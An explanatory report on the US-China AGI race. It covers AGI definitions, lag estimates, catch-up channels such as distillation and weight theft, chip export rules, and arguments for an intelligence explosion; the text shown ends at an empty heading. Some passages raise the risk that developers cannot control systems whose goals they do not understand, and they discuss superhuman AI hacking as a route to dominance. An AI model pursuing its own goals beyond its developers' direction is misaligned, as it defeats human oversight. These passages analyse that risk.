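# Does it matter whether the United States or China reaches AGI first, and would AGI replace existing systems?

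## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Nobody has settled how to measure that, and companies, governments and researchers use the term for different things. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and politicians, most openly in Washington, describe the work as a race between the two. A common belief is that the country that reaches AGI first will dominate the rest. Another, more common among investors and technology commentators, is that a general system would replace the software people now use, and perhaps the companies and public bodies that run on it. Both beliefs depend on the assumption that a capability, once built, soon produces economic, military or political results.

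### What politicians and executives claimed in 2026

President Donald Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that whichever country was number one would win the race, and that the United States was "substantially" number one, according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump the next day, during a visit to Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he argued against slowing down. He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, an Associated Press report published by WSVN.

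Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further on 8 September. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event in Washington, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, links the remark to Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026) reports him saying that even a defence budget of $1.5 trillion would not protect the country in that case. Yet on the same day, at a university in Dallas, he said that China could never overtake the United States because its companies only copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The two speeches conflict, because if copying can never produce a lead,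 the catastrophe he described in Washington cannot happen and gives no reason to hurry.

"Winning", "being number one" and "pulling away" also mean different things, and a country can reach a capability first and have its rival catch up a few months later. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, an analysis from the week of their September summit, says it is unclear what winning would mean or whether the race has a finish line.

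President Xi Jinping has not spoken as bluntly as Trump. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the reporters of that analysis that she thinks Beijing also sees a race and regards AI as a way to maximise power. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* includes a remark by Victor Gao, vice-president of the Chinese think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, that China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. He contrasted China's open-source approach with American closed systems. Like Bessent, he assumes that dominance is achievable.

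The belief that AI would replace software had its most visible effect on the stock market. In February 2026 investors sold software shares in several countries, partly because a new release from Anthropic had raised fears of disruption in data and professional services. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*. He later argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, would use existing tools just as people do, according to The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"*. Huang has a financial interest in the answer because Nvidia sells computers designed for such agents.

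### Weak and strong definitions of AGI

Huang also told Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. He could hold both that AGI existed and that software would survive it because Fridman's test for AGI was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called this test very unusual. It is a weak definition, since a system might pass with one popular product and still be unable to plan a military campaign or run a hospital. Both of the large claims look implausible under this definition. Many companies are already worth more than $1 billion, and hosting one more does not make a country dominant. A new company of that size would not displace existing accounting programs and databases either, and would probably need them itself.

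OpenAI's Charter sets a more demanding definition of AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do many kinds of work without a person directing every step. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he believed Astra qualified as AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before. OpenAI did not formally make Brockman's claim in its launch materials.

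The test results are consistent with either view. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 72.6 per cent on operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could retain its reasoning between moves and 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions that allow comparison between companies. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said the result did not prove AGI because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. None of these scores measures the share of economically valuable work that Astra can do better than people, which the charter's definition depends on.

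Huang declared again after the launch that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and said that Astra met only one or two points of his own ten-point definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Brockman and Marcus were judging the same model, and they differ mostly in where they set the threshold for AGI.

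Some writers set the threshold for AGI far higher still. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, treats AGI and superintelligence as one thing, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all relevant or useful domains. Someone using that definition can put AGI decades away without disputing any of Astra's scores. The claims about dominance and replacement then become nearly true by definition, because an intellect far beyond humans in every useful domain would be far beyond them in weapons design, diplomacy and writing payroll software. They are not entirely true by definition, because the intellect would still need factories, electricity and time, and people would still have to decide to hand their affairs over to it.

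This report distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive fields. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, defines superintelligence similarly. He reports that many leaders of AI laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, and that if they are right, superintelligence could come within three to five years. He thinks the whole geopolitical effect of AI depends on which trajectory the technology follows.

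A third term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term is defined by these effects, it is useful for discussing consequences but cannot help establish whether a capability would have them. This report uses the middle definition of AGI, AI that can do most cognitive tasks at the level of a skilled human, because it leaves both questions open.

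### Lead and conversion time

A country's lead is how many months before another country it reaches a given AI capability. Its conversion time is how long it then needs to get economic, military or political results from that capability. People who say that the first country wins are making a claim about both, though they seldom mention conversion time.

Suppose, for illustration, that country A builds AGI six months before country B, but A needs five years to put it to use and B needs only four. B would have its results 4.5 years after A's breakthrough (0.5 + 4), six months before A.

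More generally, let *L* be A's lead, and let *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> be the two conversion times. A gets results first only if *C*<sub>A</sub> < *L* + *C*<sub>B</sub>. With a six-month lead, for example, A's conversion must take less than six months longer than B's. A faces a stricter condition if it wants to act while B still lacks the capability, for instance to stop B from ever acquiring it. A must then finish converting within its lead, so that *C*<sub>A</sub> < *L*, however long B's conversion would take. The figures below are invented, and the times in the fourth and fifth columns are measured from A's breakthrough.

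| A's lead | A's conversion time | B's conversion time | A has results after | B has results after | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 4 years | 5 years | 4.5 years | B overtakes A |
| 6 months | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5.5 years | A is first by six months, but B has had AGI for 4.5 years by then |
| 2 years | 5 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | A is first by a year, but B has had AGI for three years by then |
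| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | A can act for three months before B has AGI |

Only the last row resembles what Bessent described. In the second and third rows, A has a first-mover advantage, meaning it is better off than if it had come second, but B has years to prepare with AGI of its own. Conversion time also varies with the use, so the same country could be first to one result and second to another. An attack on a computer network needs little beyond computers and a way in, whereas a new class of submarine needs shipyards, steel and trained crews.

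### When the order of arrival would be decisive

A lead changes over time as rivals copy and leaders keep improving. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who earlier built AI systems in the US government, discuss this problem in a Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They think confident policy arguments about AI rest on hidden assumptions, which they expose with three either-or questions.

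One framework describes eight possible worlds by combining the answers to three questions. The first is whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", with impressive results in areas such as mathematics and coding, weakness in others, and a limit that holds at least for a while. The second is whether a rival can catch up easily, through espionage, leaked models or distillation, or only with difficulty, because frontier capability depends on hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using existing technology because it expects to be able to imitate later.

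| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What reaching the frontier first brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possibly lasting superiority for whichever country gets there |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | American primacy, at least until others start to race |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | A short advantage, and a period of danger for the country behind |
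| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period in which the United States stands alone |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A useful lead in a long contest, with adoption increasingly important |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead and time to entrench it |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little that lasts; the gains go to whoever commercialises and spreads AI faster |
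| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Little that lasts; the contest resembles the one over 5G networks |

Being first comes closest to being decisive in Worlds One and Two, where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman are more careful than the politicians. They do not assume that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, would make a lead impossible to close, as some people expect, and treat that as the limiting case. They also expect China to switch to racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence alone. In Worlds Three and Four the leader gets a temporary advantage, and its value depends on whether the leader can use it before it ends, which is the test in the last row of the earlier table. In the remaining four worlds being first helps, sometimes a good deal, but it does not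 settle the contest.

AGI in the middle sense, a system that does most cognitive work as well as a skilled human, could appear in any of the eight worlds. It may or may not lead to superintelligence, so if one country built it, we would still not know which row of the table applied. China's strategy affects who gets there first and how close the race is. It has much less effect on the value of being first, which depends mainly on the nature of AI progress and how hard it is to catch up.

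Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each of their axes is a spectrum, and that American policy can move the world along them, for example by tightening or loosening export controls on chips. The lack of an axis for conversion time is a more serious limitation of their matrix than the simplified axes. They list robotics and advanced manufacturing among the things that turn "digital intelligence into productive capacity", and recommend them in most futures. But if a superintelligence took ten years to reach factories and armed forces, a follower would have ten years to catch up even in World One. They also write as advisers to Washington, and have little to say about the case in which Beijing arrives first. RAND, a research organisation, has drawn up eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and in the geopolitical result. It describes the world-changing effects it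 studies as significant but perhaps unlikely.

### The main schools of opinion

Opinion on the race falls roughly into three schools, which disagree partly about which world we are in. The first, represented by Trump and Bessent, expects a prize for whoever reaches AGI first. Telos' *The geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) ties that prize to superintelligence in particular, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a lead of only months could be enough to win it. This position requires something close to World One and a short conversion time.

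A second school gives priority to diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. "AI isn't the moon landing," says Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by MyJoyOnline. She thinks the United States may lead at the frontier while China gains enormous leverage by making capable AI cheap, open and ubiquitous. On this view, a country can come second in every laboratory result and still do well, as country B does in the illustration.

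The third school believes the danger lies in the systems themselves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, told the Associated Press that developers were building minds at or above the human level without understanding what those minds want. He urged the United States and China to slow down together. If he is right about control, it matters much less which country reaches AGI first, because a country gains little from being first to build a system it cannot direct.

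## How large the American lead is and why leads shrink

How much the order of arrival matters depends first on *L*, the lead in months. Nobody can measure the lead for AGI in advance, but several organisations measure it for current models. Most of their estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Most of the known errors in these estimates make the American lead look smaller than it is.

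### How evaluators turn test scores into months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no more than one point above the current best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until 14 months after its release. American companies developed every model at the frontier in those years.

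Epoch AI's newer estimate covers January to May 2026 and compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The open models' lag can defensibly be put at four, six or seven months, depending on how it is measured. Epoch's average of four months comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's own score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap represents about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

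Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's results rarely match an earlier American model's exactly. According to scaling01's newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an evaluator can estimate the lead using the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, the one that scores just below it, or trend lines fitted to both countries' results. scaling01 prefers trend lines.

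The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also fits trend lines. Its statistical method comes from school examinations, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. If model *i* has capability *θ*<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

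so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

The choice of tests explains the difference. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it knew the results. Tuning may not be the whole explanation, since mathematics scores so close to 100 leave little room for a gap. *How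 far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

By July the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

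The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. But the models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps the institute had recorded.

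Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not matched those jumps. In one 32-step simulated attack it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most recent estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and dated 16 October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Because Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, this estimate does not establish that the gap has widened again, but it also doesn't suggest that the gap is about to close.

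| Evaluator | Follower | Tasks | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
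| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The American lead can look small as a percentage, because a percentage depends on where the scale begins. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the two countries' top models 2.7 per cent apart. On Epoch's index, the 8-point gap of early 2026 is about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score of 158, yet American companies needed roughly seven months to gain those points.

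### What the estimates leave out

These estimates cover only models that evaluators can obtain. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American company is using a stronger model internally, the true lead is longer than the measured one. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but a company that builds its reputation by publishing weights has less reason to do so.

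The lag of open-weight models is also an imperfect measure of China's lag. Alibaba sells Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The error is small at present because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The measure would become misleading if the best Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, because the open-weight lag would then grow without any change in China's position.

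More seriously, benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. A score describes one copy working on one task, whereas a country that wants to use AGI for research or cyber defence needs many thousands of copies working at once. Two countries with equally capable models could therefore have very unequal amounts of AI labour. Cheaper models offset part of this gap. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. Prices also reflect profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how many chips each model needs.

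### How a follower catches up

Published research is the oldest channel, and it often helps a follower just by showing that an approach works. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and disclosed little about how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI describes as a rival to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek then published its method, so American labs could learn from it too. Chinese researchers now produce much of the field's leading work, and Caixin Global puts China's share of the top papers at 41 per cent.

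Open weights let a follower adapt a finished model. They now do little to help China catch the United States, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. They do help Chinese laboratories keep up with one another, and they would let a third country come within months of the frontier without training a large model of its own.

Distillation takes more from the American companies, and it requires only a leading model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might produce, and this helps explain why companies struggle to stop distillation.

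A lab that distills a rival's model can only copy the answers that the public version gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's weak cyber results support the accusation by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic. A plausible explanation is that American companies block advanced hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. But the results are weak evidence of distillation, since a lab that had never distilled anything might also be worse at hacking. Even if the accusation is correct, distillation cannot fully explain Kimi's abilities, because the lab doing the copying still has to design and train a capable model of its own. Bessent's claim that copiers can never overtake holds only if they do no original work.

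Theft of model weights would close the gap fastest. The weights are files, and a thief who copied them from a company's servers would have that company's best model at once, even if the company had not released it. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and would not automatically gain the skills and data needed to build its successor, so the lead could reopen as the company developed better models. Stealing an AGI would matter far more than stealing one of today's models, because the AGI could do the research that the thief's staff could not.

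Researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, so the American lead can shrink when they move to China. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned there from the United States. But Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, argues that such cases are misleading. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of computing power leaves researchers less freedom to test ideas. Judging by these numbers, the movement of staff has so far done more to preserve the American lead than to shrink it.

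Reaching a given level of capability takes less computation over time, which helps every follower, even one that copies nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142 on Epoch's index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 came out ten months later and scores about 145, with an estimated 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a seventh as many. Better algorithms and data explain some of the saving, and distillation may explain some too. But the leader can also use better algorithms and put the computation it saves into training a larger model. More efficient training therefore helps a follower match the leader's earlier models but doesn't necessarily narrow the current gap.

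### What keeps the leader ahead

The strongest American advantage is in chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced processors for months, and research takes many more, because most experiments fail. Qian argues that China is limited by how many advanced chips and how much memory it can get. Some commentators expect China's electricity supply, about twice the size of America's, to make up for worse chips, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity. Plentiful power also makes inefficient chips cheaper to run without increasing the number a company can get.

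Capital and revenue pay for them. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because it sets a recent monthly rate against a past year and Z.ai has been doubling its revenue annually, but the gap is still a factor of several hundred. Z.ai can instead raise money from investors, who valued it at about $65 billion in July. American companies could also lose revenue as Chinese models catch up. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, and cheaper Chinese models are competing for the same customers.

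Secrecy slows the flow of ideas, but a company cannot easily keep a model secret and also earn money from it. Selling access lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation, while withholding access gives up the income that pays for the next generation of chips. A private company can only soften this trade-off, for instance by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning or checking its customers more closely, though a government-funded project could escape it.

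### Chip sales to China in November 2026

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

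On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that sales under the licences were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. It also reports that the United States still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt raises doubts about the future of the licensing agreement between the two governments.

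A rule from the day before may matter more. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November the Trump administration moved to restrict sales to operators that could offer such remote access (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Licensed sales at the last quarter's pace would have come to less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more American computing power by renting chips than by importing them. Kress disputed that the rules would affect total revenue, since other customers are waiting for the chips. China's commerce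 ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

Export controls take effect slowly, because chips already in China keep working and a model in training today uses hardware bought a year or more ago. The lag measured in late 2026 therefore mostly reflects earlier rules. If the November restrictions stay in place, they should start to affect models in 2027, unless Chinese chip makers make up the shortfall first.

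### Whether a lead can last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes what he calls the durable-lead assumption, the belief that governments can gain a lasting advantage by dropping safety rules to move faster. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that AI is software and spreads quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He thinks it is a bad trade to give up oversight permanently for an advantage that lasts months.

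His percentages have the weakness already described and are not conclusive, but the measurements in months support part of his case. Almost every capability that an American company releases appears in a Chinese model within about a year, often sooner. If the American government planned to keep a particular capability to itself for several years, it would have no precedent since 2023 to rely on.

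The best case for a durable lead rests on the same record. China has matched one American model after another, but each time the American companies had already moved on. By Epoch's measure they were about seven months ahead on average over three years, and the estimates for 2026 are not clearly shorter. The advantages in chips and revenue could also reinforce each other, since better models bring in money for more chips. And if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, seven months is a gap of about 8 points, and at twice that pace it would be 16.

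Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what a country wants to do with its lead. Staying seven months ahead year after year is a commercial advantage in selling AI services. But if a use requires the rival to lack the capability altogether, the leader has to finish within the lag (*C*<sub>A</sub> < *L*). A lead of four to eight months may be long enough to find and repair weaknesses in important software before others can exploit them, but it is much too short to build a fleet or re-equip an industry. Abiri is therefore right about most of the uses that politicians have in mind, unless AGI changes how quickly the leader can improve.

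Deregulation may not lengthen the lead at all. The measurements don't show that American companies are seven months ahead because they face fewer rules, and the evidence on chips and money offers a simpler explanation.

### Whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI

A small American lead matters more because several Chinese laboratories say plainly that they are pursuing AGI too. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, and the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Such statements also attract staff and investors, as they do in California, but the models these companies release are general systems of the same kind as the American ones.

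The state's position is harder to determine. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations often give this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which already describes chatbots. The 2017 national AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 but sets no date for AGI. The more recent "AI Plus" policy focuses on getting AI into ordinary use. Qian warns that foreign observers regularly mistake ambitions in central policy documents for achievements, so even an explicit AGI target would be little evidence of progress towards AGI.

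The balance of Chinese state spending suggests that Beijing worries more about depending on foreign chips than about when any particular model arrives. A national fund for AI companies set up in early 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, while the third round of the state semiconductor fund, from 2024, has 344 billion. Neither figure includes local subsidies or cheap loans from state banks.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 chip is the most telling evidence. A government that believed AGI was two years away and that the first country to reach it would win everything would probably have let the chips in. Instead, while the American licences were in force, about 600,000 of them sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing wanted technology companies to use domestic processors, according to Financial Express. An H200 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a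 second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 600,000 of them could repeat the training of GPT-5, which Epoch AI tentatively puts at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in a little over three days. Real training would take longer, since nobody could coordinate so many chips that well.

Alternatively, a government that expects a long contest might refuse the chips so that its own industry has customers and Washington cannot cut off the supply halfway through. Nvidia's halt in November shows that this fear was reasonable. Such a government would still be pursuing AGI, but more slowly. The public evidence is consistent with Chinese companies trying to build AGI with whatever chips they can get, under a government that supports them but has not organised a crash programme. A secret programme remains possible, though it would compete with those companies for scarce chips and memory. Beijing could also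 change its mind quickly because the laboratories already exist, and Sullivan and Feldman expect it to do so if the United States pulls far ahead.

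## How a lead of months could become permanent

A lead of about seven months is too short for most of the uses politicians have in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the best-known argument that AGI would change this. He thinks the first country to build AGI could use it for AI research, pull far ahead within months and then dominate everyone else. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gives him a financial interest in the forecast, which is a reason to check his premises but not to reject them.

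### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An AGI can do the work of an AI researcher, and its developer can run a great many copies. The chapter summaries that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published for a talk by Aschenbrenner mention hundreds of millions.
2. The copies make AI progress much faster. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms normally make AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of such gains, a factor of about 100,000, into roughly a year.
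3. A lead of months then becomes a large gap in capability, because the leader might have strongly superhuman systems while the follower still had human-level ones.
4. The leader turns that gap into military and economic dominance.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. Automated researchers might run out of good ideas, for example, or a country might have far better AI and still lack the factories to build weapons with it.

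Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can bring military dominance. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, and a lead of months to be enough if AI progress accelerates very sharply.

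The analogy leaves out the time needed to turn designs into weapons. The coalition won with tanks, aircraft and trained crews that already existed, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's forces before the leading country had built anything. He even expects that country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which is much harder.

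He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months during the acceleration to make sure it still controlled its systems, while a leader two months ahead could not. Such a pause would cut the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured to one month, and the leader could not also use those six months to pursue dominance.

### When research by AI accelerates

Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress would accelerate depends on which effect is stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which a fixed stock of chips runs one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AGI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs.

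Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two AGIs can write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish in 1.5 months, and progress speeds up.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months that each doubling takes | Result | *r* |
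|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows | About 0.6 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates | About 1.7 |

The last column gives the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If *S* is software capability and *R* is all the research done so far, then *S* is proportional to *R*<sup>*r*</sup>. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of new research per month is proportional to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is *r* times the growth rate of *R*, so it is proportional to

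*S* ÷ *R* = *S* ÷ *S*<sup>1/*r*</sup> = *S*<sup>1 − 1/*r*</sup>

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before, so as software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Software can improve quickly even if its growth is slowing. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times as capable in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

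Forethought estimates *r* by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly research effort grew. For image recognition the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, and for programs that solve logic problems 3.5. Forethought then adjusts upwards because these figures leave out entirely new abilities and the improvements developers make after training. Its best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. The adjustment is a matter of judgement, and without it several of the estimates are too close to 1 to establish whether *r* is above or below 1.

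### Chips, experiments and training time

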